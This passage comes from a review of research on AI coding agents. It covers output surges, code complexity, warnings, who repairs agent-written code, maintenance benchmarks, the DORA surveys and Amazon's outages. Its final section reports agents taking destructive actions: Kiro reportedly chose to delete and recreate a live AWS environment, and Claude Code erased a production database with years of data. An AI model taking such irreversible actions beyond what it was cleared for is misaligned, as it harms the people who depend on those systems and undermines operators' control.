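The paper's text gives larger losses than its table does. In the text, doubling complexity cuts added lines by 64.5% and doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%, and the 2026 version keeps both figures. The coefficients in the table imply cuts of 39% and 33%. The same page also states that Cursor's benefit would be cancelled if complexity reached about 4.3 times its old level, or if warnings reached about 5.9 times theirs. Those thresholds match the table, so the percentages in the text are probably mistakes.

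Even 22% may be an overestimate, because the coefficient compares projects with the same amount of code, and much of the rise in complexity came from projects growing. In another model by He et al. that held code size fixed, Cursor raised complexity by only 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. A 9% increase in complexity would reduce the number of lines added the next month by about 6%.

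The researchers agree that this feedback is too weak to have ended the surge. Their other explanation is that developers stopped using Cursor. Developers would first try it on work it does well, such as quick prototypes, then get frustrated by unfamiliar code and awkward bugs and go back to their old habits. In support, the researchers point out that output was still higher in months when somebody edited the project's Cursor files. This is weak evidence, since busy months are more likely to include such an edit.

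Developers may also have set up Cursor just as they started a large piece of work, which could explain some of the surge. Demirer et al. found a similar increase for Docker, which contains no AI. To check that the projects weren't just dying off, as young open-source projects often do, He et al. counted only months with at least ten commits. The pattern remained but was weaker.

If abandonment is the main reason, the study provides little evidence about developers who keep using the tool. Testing the effect of more AI requires projects that already use one AI tool and then add another.

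### Adding agents to an AI editor

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers studied projects with at least ten pull requests from coding agents, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They identified these requests by traces such as branch names beginning with "claude/", and took the month of a project's first one as its adoption date. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025.

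They then divided the adopters into 401 projects that had never shown any sign of an AI editor and 117 that had settings files for Cursor, GitHub Copilot or a similar editor before adopting an agent. Each group had its own controls with the same history of AI use. The table gives the average changes after the projects adopted agents, and an asterisk marks those that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

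| Change after adopting agents | Projects new to AI | Projects with an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines that are comments | +4%* | +22% |

The paper's headline figures, rises of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, are close to the plain averages of the two columns.

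Projects new to AI sped up and were still adding 49% to 109% more lines in the six months after the first jump. Projects with an AI editor made 16% to 28% more commits for about three months, but by the sixth month their commits were 35% below the expected level and their added lines were 61% below. The sixth-month figures cover only projects that had adopted by May, because the data end in November 2025.

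This result weakens the case for heavier AI use as a remedy. Teams that already coded with AI and then adopted more of it got hardly any lasting increase in output and ended up with more complex code. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already made the easy gains with their AI editors.

Project size could also explain much of this pattern. The median project with an AI editor had received 740 pull requests, compared with 122 for projects new to AI, and a large project with many contributors can't accept new code as freely as a small one. The researchers think the maturity of these projects limited how fast agents' changes could be merged. Comparing large and small projects with the same history of AI use would help separate the effect of size from that of earlier AI use.

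The second group is also small, with 117 adopters and 73 controls. Given the standard errors, the effect on added lines could be anywhere from a 35% fall to a 36% rise, and the effect on warnings anywhere from a 5% fall to a 49% rise. The rise in complexity is more statistically certain, but complexity in these projects was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent-written pull request, so agents can't have caused that part of the rise. The editor might have, in which case AI would still be responsible, but the estimate would overstate the effect of agents.

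The 43% rise in complexity is also odd, because these projects weren't adding more lines, and most of the extra complexity in the Cursor study came with extra code. Either the agents wrote code with more branches and nesting than the code it replaced, or some of the difference was there from the start. Complexity can't explain why these projects slowed down so much, because even the largest monthly rise in the group, 62%, would reduce added lines by only 29% if the coefficient from the Cursor study applied here.

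### A few pages of instructions

These averages hide large differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the same projects to see whether those with written instructions for their AI tools fared better. The instructions are usually short text files saved with the code. One might tell the agent never to use unexplained numbers in the code, or to run the style checker before it reports a task as finished. More elaborate setups define named agents with separate roles, or workflows in which several agents pass work to each other.

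The researchers concentrated on projects new to AI, of which 214 had no such files and 182 had some. After agents arrived, complexity rose 53% in the projects without files and 27% in the projects with them, while warnings rose 24% and 14%, respectively. The projects with files had these smaller increases even though their added lines rose more, by 69% compared with 48%. If the files caused the difference, a team could cut the rise in complexity by about half by spending an afternoon writing them.

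Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer three explanations but can't choose between them. The files may restrain the agent directly. Careful teams, which also review more strictly and test more, may be more likely to use the files. Or the files may help a team learn by giving everyone one place to record what works. The researchers add that teams with files may have been using better models.

The timing makes direct restraint less convincing as the full explanation. Only 3.8% of the projects with files, about seven of the 182, had saved their first one before the month they adopted the agent. Files written in that month could still have shaped most of what followed, but the researchers sorted projects by whether they had files in November 2025, so a file written in October counts the same as one written in May. They argue that this makes their estimate too small, because some teams will have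 written files in response to bad code. The bias could also go the other way, if teams write instructions only after the agent has proved useful.

The learning explanation also has a problem. A record of lessons should grow, but in a separate sample of 441 company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never changed 74% of these files after first saving them.

There may not be a difference to explain. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates for complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 0.187 has a standard error of about 0.14, and chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The evidence for a gap in warnings is weaker still. This check is rough because the two groups share controls, but it supports the researchers' description of the result as a hypothesis to test.

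The Cursor study gives another reason for doubt. He and colleagues found adopters by searching for Cursor's instruction and settings files, so all 806 projects had the kind of file that is supposed to help. Their complexity still rose 42% and their warnings 30%, more than in the projects with files here. The tools were older and the instructions may have been poor, but having a file evidently doesn't guarantee much. An experiment could settle the question by giving standard instructions to a random half of the projects about to adopt an agent. Until someone runs it, writing the file is still sensible because it takes so little effort.

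### What the scores measure

SonarQube warnings range from security holes to badly named variables. For the Cursor projects, He and colleagues sorted about 195,000 warnings into twenty categories and compared the average number of new ones per month before and after adoption. Naming, style and leftovers such as unused variables accounted for nearly half of the net increase. Logic errors and security problems also rose, but accounted for less than 4% of it. Warnings about outdated programming interfaces fell, perhaps because the models had learned from recent code. This was a convenience sample with no comparison group, so it describes the kinds of warnings better than it measures Cursor's effect. It suggests that a 30% rise in warnings reflects a lot of untidy code and a few more real defects.

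The complexity figure is a total for the whole project. If a project grows by 40% and the new code is exactly like the old, its complexity also grows by about 40%, and its users may have 40% more features. Dividing by the amount of code adjusts for this growth, but it can make a project seem to have improved when it has only grown. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agentic tools, most often Claude Code, with 77 that hadn't. It counted flaws in the programs' overall structure, such as two parts that each depend on the other. After adoption, flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the code had grown by 12.8% while the number of flaws had barely changed (up 1.1%, well within chance).

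The Java result is still fairly good news for AI users, because the extra code didn't bring a matching number of new structural flaws. But the effect was still growing when measurements stopped six months after adoption, so the flaws may yet catch up. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found no broad decline in code quality after adoption. It used open-source projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI tools, some from as late as March 2026. Neither study contradicts the Cursor results outright, since they covered different projects and structural flaws are different from code-level warnings. But they do make it risky to assume that newer tools cause the same problems.

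These scores may not reflect the cost of maintenance. Complexity scores were designed with human readers in mind, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they may penalise AI-written code that is awkward to read but easy for a machine to check. If agents do the later maintenance, the code may not need to be readable to people, but only if tangled code takes agents no extra work. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 agent-written pull requests, reports in its title that a different quality score predicts how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) an AI reviewer uses.

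The link between complexity and later output in the Cursor study is the most direct evidence here that the scores matter to people, but the study measures output in lines of code. A project that has become complex because it is nearly finished will also add fewer lines the next month, even if nobody is struggling with the code. A better test would time similar repairs in simple and complex parts of the same program, or follow individual AI-written changes to see who has to fix them.

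Developers' impressions are mixed. Fang and colleagues surveyed 25 developers, who considered other people's AI-generated code harder to maintain than their own. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but it fits reviewers' complaint that they have to reconstruct the reasons behind code that no person wrote, a difficulty SonarQube does not measure.

### Volunteers and companies

Many of these projects are very different from a software company's. A quarter of the Cursor adopters had a single contributor. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that, among newer projects, many of the accounts with the most agent-using projects belong to individuals. One developer created more agent-using projects during the study period than Microsoft did.

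Volunteers can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, while a company that has paid for licences and training, and perhaps ordered its engineers to use AI, will keep going for longer. He and colleagues therefore expect the brief surge to be partly specific to open source. Longer use could give company engineers time to learn the tool, which the J-curve depends on, but it could also keep them using something that doesn't help. A volunteer's decision to give up on a tool is at least some evidence about its value.

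Companies also tend to have compulsory reviews, more tests and staff whose job is to find defects, which might stop poor code before it enters the product. That would fit Chen and Stratton's firms, where reviewers sent more work back but bug reports didn't rise significantly. A project with three contributors may have nobody to send work back, so the extra code would go straight in and add warnings and complexity. The two sets of studies may therefore describe the same problem, seen during review in companies and in the code itself in small projects. If so, a company that shortens its review queue by checking less carefully should expect its code to become more like that of the Cursor projects.

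## Who repairs AI-written code after it is merged

Scores for a whole project don't reveal whose code needs repair, so several research groups have followed individual AI-written changes after the merge. Discussions of this work often run three claims together: that AI puts more flaws into each line, that AI produces more lines, and that flaws in AI-written code stay longer. All three affect how many unrepaired flaws a project has:

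unrepaired flaws = lines written × flaws per line × share of flaws that remain.

Chen and Stratton's November estimate is that the firms they studied wrote 44% more code with agents. A team with that increase would end up with 44% more flaws in its new code, even if AI's lines were as good as people's and developers repaired them just as fast. A newer model would have to put 31% fewer flaws into each line to bring the number back to where it was.

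### Commits that name an AI tool

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 302,600 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The researchers included a commit only if its record names the tool, for example in the author's email address or in a line that credits Claude as co-author. Two of them checked a random 100 commits by hand and confirmed 99; the other came from a project that was no longer online. The method is precise, but it misses AI-written code that developers commit under their own names, and people may have edited some of the code in the commits it finds.

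For each commit, the researchers ran static-analysis programs on the changed files as they stood just before and just after the commit. They attributed a warning to the commit if it was new and concerned a line the commit had changed. They also had to match old warnings to their new positions, because if a commit adds ten lines at the top of a file, every existing warning moves down ten lines, and comparing line numbers alone would count them all as new.

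The tools introduced 484,366 issues. Most (89.3%) were code smells, which don't break code but make it harder to maintain. Another 6.0% were errors that can make a program fail, and 4.7% were possible security problems. The most common issue was code that catches every kind of error. In the open-source project ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote a few lines that load a data file and, if anything goes wrong, continue without reporting it. More than four in five of the errors that can make a program fail were names that the code used but never defined. Devin introduced one of these into a project called Firecrawl, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

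Of the commits, 9.1% introduced at least one issue, and those averaged 17.5 issues each. The share of commits with issues was 7.5% for Copilot, 9.4% for Devin, 10.9% for Cursor, 11.5% for Claude and 14.8% for Gemini. Claude had the most issues per commit (1.95) and Devin the fewest (0.89). Liu and colleagues conclude that a team can't avoid the problem by switching tools. The figures don't show which tool is best, though, because a tool that people trust with larger jobs will make larger commits, which contain more code that could be flagged.

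Commits by the same tools removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a slight net reduction. However, they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed.

In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the issues remained. The share was similar for old and new issues, at 22.8% for those older than nine months and 21.3% for those less than three months old. Developers therefore seem to remove most issues early or not at all. Removal doesn't always mean repair, because an issue also counted as gone if somebody had deleted or rewritten the file. The researchers also searched every branch, so some of the issues may have been in work that never reached the main version.

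The 22.7% figure is also less certain than it looks. The researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and their reported accuracy figures imply that 48 of those were still in the code. A few commits with huge numbers of short-lived warnings may be lowering the overall share.

### More code, worse code or slower repair

The claim about volume has the best support. Liu and colleagues found more than 100,000 surviving issues by February 2026, up from a few hundred in early 2025. In the last three months of the data, the tools made 2.6 times as many commits as in a three-month period half a year earlier, while issues per commit rose only about 5%, from 1.57 to 1.64. Nearly all the growth in new issues therefore came from more commits. Issues per commit didn't fall even though the models had improved a good deal, which is a bad sign for teams waiting for newer tools to lower that rate, unless the commits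 had also become longer.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written lines have more flaws. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to agents' lines 46% more often. Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses than people's.

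The 46% figure depends on which commits Xia and Miller counted as corrections, which they judged mostly from the commits' descriptions and the types of file they touched. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the analysis on data from 215 other projects, and the result changed with how commits were sorted. In their tests, language models agreed with human judges about as well as two people agree with each other, but keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller used keyword rules first, then a language model for unclear cases. Their labels matched a researcher's almost perfectly on a sample of 100 commits, so the finding may well hold for their projects.

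Reversal rates also differ by tool. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed Codex's pull requests about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not clearly differ from the rate for people. In the Java projects that Larsen and Moghaddam studied, structural flaws per thousand lines fell after the projects began using agents. It is reasonable to expect more security problems from AI-written code, but the evidence does not show that the code is generally worse line for line.

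Whether flaws stay longer in AI-written code than in human-written code is unknown, because none of these studies tracked flaws in both. Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison because it would have included unmarked AI code. The 22.7% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of their own issues that people leave in place.

The nearest substitute is how long lines last before somebody changes them. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that, when each pull request counted equally, agents' lines were 17% less likely than people's to be changed at any given moment. Rahman and colleagues tried 88 versions of this comparison. Code from agents that work under a person's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than people's code more often than chance would explain. They found no reliable difference for Devin, which works on its own. A line may last because it works or because nobody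 has fixed its flaws.

### Who makes the changes

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects over the same period. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the people's. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole study the agents' files received only 9% fewer commits (1,543 against 1,695).

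The reasons for the changes differed too. New features accounted for 21.8% of the commits to agents' files and 15.1% of those to people's files, while bug fixes accounted for 11.7% (181 commits) and 16.8% (284 commits). This appears to contradict Xia and Miller, but Sawada and colleagues counted commits to whole files and sorted them with a program that is right about 78% of the time.

Fewer fixes don't necessarily mean better code. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid files they don't understand, and that some of the files may hardly be used. Teams may also have had agents write the less important files. The many new features could mean that the agents' first versions left out things the project needed.

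Agents made 17% of the commits to files written by agents and only 7% of the commits to files written by people. People made the rest. The researchers identified agents by account name, so if a developer had Claude Code write a repair and committed it under a personal account, it counted as a person's work. The true share of repairs written by AI is therefore probably higher than 17%, though someone still had to notice the problem and start the tool. Rahman and colleagues counted in several ways and also found that people made most of the changes each time. When an agent did change agents' code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it.

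Agents usually write most of the commits in repairs that an agent starts. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined pull requests that fixed earlier agent-written ones. When an agent had opened the fix, agents wrote an average of 87.4% of the commits that followed. When a person had opened it, agents' share was below 1%, judging by their signatures. Codex doesn't sign its commits, so neither this study nor the one by Sawada and colleagues could measure its contribution.

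The amount of repair work also depends on the project. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was higher in one month, corrective work increased in the next, including the work done by people. For every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review, the upkeep of agents' code relative to people's was about 6% higher. If the relationship is causal and holds over a wide range, a project that stops reviewing half of its changes would raise this relative upkeep by about a third (1.06 to the power of 5 is 1.34). Projects that skip reviews probably skip other precautions too, so the lack of review may not explain the whole difference.

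### Agents that have to build on their own code

These records show what agents did in 2025 and early 2026, when few teams asked them to maintain a program for months. Controlled tests can show what happens when they are asked to. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that each grow over several steps, with 196 steps in total.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching program code. It starts with an empty folder and a description of a command that searches Python files for a given text or pattern. After it writes the program, the researchers run hidden tests on it without telling the agent the result. In the second step, the agent gets its program back, with no memory of the earlier conversation, and has to add support for JavaScript and C++. The third step adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections,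 and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that built the first version around Python alone now has to rework it. A step counts as solved only if the program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier steps.

The researchers also measure what they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. (A function is a named piece of a program that does one job.) Each function has a mass:

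mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose the search tool has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, which gives it a mass of 12 × √36 = 72. It also has four small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, which have a mass of 12 each and 48 in total. Erosion is 72/120, or 60%. If the agent handles the two new languages by adding branches to the large function until it has a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, its mass becomes 160 and erosion rises to 160/208, or 77%. If the agent writes two more small functions of the same size instead, erosion falls to 72/144, or 50%.

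Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 68% in their programs. In 473 Python projects from GitHub, it averaged 34% and rose over time in 53% of them. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models in the paper, solved 14.8% of the steps, and no model solved a whole problem.

Newer models have barely raised that score. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 16.3%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 14.3% and Fable 5.1 with 13.3%. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 196 steps, three more than GPT-5.5. Its erosion was 56%, compared with 49% for GPT-5.5 and 47% for Fable 5.1. The leaderboard didn't yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

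The scoring is strict, so an agent that misses one unusual case in the second step and never repairs it also fails every later step. Opus 5.5 passed the tests of the main functions in 74% of the steps, which makes it look much more useful as a programmer. Nobody reports how people would do on the same problems, and the GitHub projects are a different kind of software. The agents also had no reviewer and no instruction to tidy up between steps, both of which a team might arrange in practice.

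Denisov-Blanch and colleagues left open whether instruction files improve code themselves or only seem to because careful teams write them. Orlanski and colleagues tested a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, and it lowered erosion by 34% to 58% in three GPT models, so instructions can improve an agent's code directly. But the code generally still got worse from step to step, and the agents solved slightly fewer steps at a higher cost.

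Agents seem to do better when they maintain software that people designed. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects, with the two versions in each pair an average of 233 days apart. The agents had to update the older version until it passed the newer version's tests. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote at most five requirements, and another changed the code to meet them.

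Within each company's range, newer models always scored higher, and those from 2026 improved the most. But most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided breaking anything in more than half of the tasks. The evaluation made breakages more likely because the agent that wrote the code wasn't allowed to run the tests, which coding agents normally do.

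The two benchmarks may differ because agents in SWE-CI start with a structure that people built and a list of failing tests, while those in SlopCodeBench start with neither and have to build on their own early decisions.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, directly tested how the starting code affects an agent's later work. They removed some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. Then they gave an agent the same follow-up task on the agent's version and on the original human version, both of which had passed the same tests. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task collection, agents solved fewer follow-up tasks on the agent's code. In the worst case, the model GLM 4.7 solved 45.2% of tasks on human code and 32.0% on agent code.

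Complexity scores mostly didn't explain the failures. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors were better predictors, so the careless error handling that Liu and colleagues often found seems to be more than a matter of style. The models were from 2025 and early 2026, and the human-written versions may have been in their training data, which would make those versions easier for the models to build on.

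Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a larger comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, which presents a study design but no results yet, so its title is a hypothesis. Agents will redo fixes that people made before 2021, drawn from 450 established projects, and the researchers will compare how technical debt grows from release to release. This would supply the human baseline that Liu and colleagues lack. But each task starts from the code as people had left it, so the agents won't have to build on their own earlier fixes, which is the situation where SlopCodeBench found problems.

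The most favourable result for agents comes from Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026). A model has to rewrite code from a real product that kept crashing, the part that lets several people edit a document together. Fable 5 scored 91, two experienced engineers scored 89 and 96, and the older Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. If newer models can do this on other codebases, a team could have them replace tangled code instead of patching it. But the test covers only one codebase, and the score doesn't measure how much upkeep the new code needs six months later.

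## Failures in production: the DORA surveys and the outages at Amazon

Flawed code does the most damage when it makes a live product fail. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports after firms adopted agents, but they had no data on outages. Google's DORA programme asks engineers about failures every year, and in both 2024 and 2025 it found that heavier AI use was associated with less stable releases.

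DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI, which describes the J-curve, includes this cost in its calculations. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report, in DORA's model the change failure rate (the share of releases that fail and need an immediate fix) rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. A team that releases 100 changes a month would have 5 failures before adoption. If AI lets it release 150, it would have 9. Of the 4 extra failures, 2.5 come from releasing more and 1.5 from the higher rate.

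According to the same post, the report also found that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. If both figures described the same work, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.6 divided by 3.42 is 0.47), yet teams that adopt AI usually submit more of them. The 242% is a poor guide to how many more failures customers see. It may be an average of each team's own ratio, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could raise it a lot.

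### How DORA measures failure

DORA measures throughput by how long a change takes to reach the live product, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Its measure of instability combines the change failure rate with the rework rate, which is the share of releases that were unplanned and made only to fix a problem users had run into. The software industry analyst firm RedMonk points out that unplanned releases should be more common than outright failures, so the rework rate can reveal trouble that the failure rate misses.

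All of this comes from a questionnaire in which respondents estimate the figures for the main application they work on. Someone who rarely sees the incident log may not know the failure rate well.

The 2024 DORA survey had 3,000 respondents, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. DORA reported that a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that compares people who relied more on AI with people who relied less, not measurements of teams as they increased their use. DORA's explanation was that AI leads developers to submit larger changes, which are slower to review and more likely to break something. RedMonk hypothesized that the industry had worked on the wrong constraint.

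For DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DeBellis, Storer and colleagues surveyed nearly 5,000 people between 13 June and 21 July 2025 and collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data. RedMonk (2025) notes that 90% of respondents used AI at work and that the median user spent two hours a day with it. The link between AI use and throughput had turned positive, but AI use was still linked to instability. DORA concluded that teams had adapted for speed while their underlying systems hadn't yet caught up.

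When nearly everyone uses AI, the survey mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones, which makes it more relevant to the case for heavier use. Heavier use is now associated with faster delivery, but not with fewer failures. TechTarget's headline, that software delivery had "caught up" with AI coding tools, matches only the finding on speed, and it is hard to reconcile with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews became much slower.

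The J-curve predicts that both throughput and stability recover. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), a podcast episode about the return-on-investment report, puts the length of the dip at one to three months. By mid-2025 many respondents must have been past that point, but instability was still higher among heavier AI users. Throughput did recover, but practice may not be the reason, because the tools improved between the two surveys and different people answered each one.

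### Does AI amplify what is already there?

DORA's main explanation for its results is that AI amplifies the strengths of organisations that work well and the dysfunctions of those that don't. If that is right, a struggling team that adds more AI will struggle more, so it should fix its way of working first.

The evidence is a set of statistical interactions. In a simplified version, a researcher gives each respondent a score for AI use and a score for some working practice, and fits the equation

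outcome = a + b × AI + c × practice + d × (AI × practice).

One more unit of AI use then changes the outcome by b + d × practice. Suppose b is 0.1, d is 0.3, and the practice score runs from −1 for weak to 1 for strong. One more unit of AI use would be associated with a gain of 0.4 in the strongest organisations and a loss of 0.2 in the weakest. If d were zero, AI would help or hurt every organisation equally, so it would not be an amplifier.

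DORA identified seven practices that strengthen AI's benefits: a clear policy on AI, healthy internal data, AI tools that can use that data, good version control (which records every change and lets a team undo it), small batches of work, a focus on users, and a good internal platform of shared tools. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026), a manager's summary of the findings, presents the focus on users as the clearest case. AI adoption is associated with better performance when that focus is present and worse performance when it is absent. A good internal platform strengthens the link between AI and the whole organisation's performance.

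These results reveal less about failures than the word "amplifier" suggests. Sev recommends small batches and version control as protection against instability, but the benefits the summary reports for small batches are less friction and better product performance, which can both improve without releases becoming more reliable. So DORA has decent evidence that some organisations get more out of AI than others, and weaker evidence that any of the seven practices removes the extra failures.

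There is a plausible mechanism, though. Viktor Farcic, a host of DevOps Paradox, says that an agent asked to add a feature looks at how the team already does things and produces more of the same. If the existing tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random, the agent writes more flaky tests. Patel and colleagues' experiment, in which agents mostly did worse when building on agent-written code, is consistent with this.

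The thesis is also hard to prove wrong after the fact, because any success with AI can be credited to a company's existing strengths and any failure blamed on a hidden weakness. A proper test would score companies' practices before they adopt AI, predict which companies will suffer, and then check the results. Perforce (2026), which sells software-development tools, surveyed 820 technology professionals and found that 70% thought the maturity of a company's delivery practices materially affected its success with AI. The survey recorded opinions about the thesis, and more than half of the respondents were senior executives.

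### Why a yearly survey can't show cause

DORA writes that AI adoption "improves" throughput and "increases" instability, but these causal claims are stronger than its method allows. A team under pressure to release quickly might use more AI and also skip tests. A young company might do both out of habit. In either case, heavy AI use and unstable releases would go together even if AI had no effect on failures. Difference-in-differences could remove some of this bias, but it needs repeated measurements of the same teams, and DORA draws a new sample every year.

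Each respondent also answers all the questions at one time. People who like their job may rate their tools, their team's practices and its results highly, which would make all three correlate. This bias should make AI enthusiasts report fewer failures, but DORA found more. The instability result is therefore more credible than the throughput result, which the bias would help to produce. The instability result also goes against the commercial interests of Google, which sells AI coding tools. DORA's advice to build a good internal platform fits those interests better, because Google Cloud sells the components for one.

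In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026), one of DORA's leaders, advises companies to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review, both to raise productivity and to reduce instability. These two aims can conflict. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers requested far more changes after the firms began using agents, which suggests that review was also stopping bad code. A company that removes code review needs another way to catch that code.

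### What the systems record

Telemetry, the data that a company's software records about its work, does not rely on guesswork. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares the survey with telemetry from Faros's product, which tracks engineering teams. Developers using AI coding assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but measures of delivery across the organisation stayed flat.

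These figures imply about 64% more pull requests per task (1.98 divided by 1.21). The counts alone don't show whether developers were splitting their work into the smaller pieces that DORA recommends, which would be good news, or whether each task needed more follow-up corrections.

Faros has a commercial interest in the result, because a company that can't see why its delivery is flat is a likely customer. Its data also come from organisations that already pay to measure their engineers. The 98% is close to the 96% in Jellyfish's benchmark, so it too may largely reflect which teams adopt AI.

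In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, says that more output is easy to measure, but the causes of later bugs, reversals and clean-up are hard to establish. He also describes an AI assistant writing code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about CodeRabbit's systems. The code would have crashed the live database, but the company didn't release it, so no count of outages would include it.

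In InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify reports that its monthly merged changes more than doubled and that it reviewed its quality and reliability controls in response. It changed how it tests and monitors software, rolls back bad releases, prioritises workloads and automates maintenance. With twice as many changes, each must be half as likely to fail to keep the number of failures level. Even an organisation that already works well therefore has to rebuild its controls, and the amplifier thesis tends to understate this need.

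### The December disruption at Amazon

Amazon's outages show in more detail how such failures happen, although the company and the press disagree about AI's role in nearly all of them. Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week, and tracked who did.

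In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Reuters summary of the report, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

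Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

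The two accounts of the December event are more compatible than they sound. Excess permissions explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, as Amazon argues, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a whole working system to change it.

Nolan also describes a similar but smaller case, which the developer recounted himself. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what it could safely delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

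### The retail outages of March 2026

The more expensive failures happened at Amazon's online store. On 2 March 2026, customers saw wrong delivery times at the checkout. According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and reported by NDTV, this incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. Three days later, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, according to the internal documents. Someone had released a change to the live system without following the formal process for documenting and approving it.

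The Financial Times counted four severe incidents at Amazon in one week. Before a meeting about them on 10 March, an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each one spread widely. Ars Technica's version of the story, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), reports that the briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and added that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

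Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code or AWS. In that one incident, presumably the one on 2 March, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that the Financial Times has corrected some of its claims.

If the leaked figures and Amazon's statement are both right, the outage with a known link to AI accounts for about 2% of the orders lost on those two days. The larger outage happened because a change went through without the required approval. This is a strong reason not to describe the March outages simply as failures of AI-written code.

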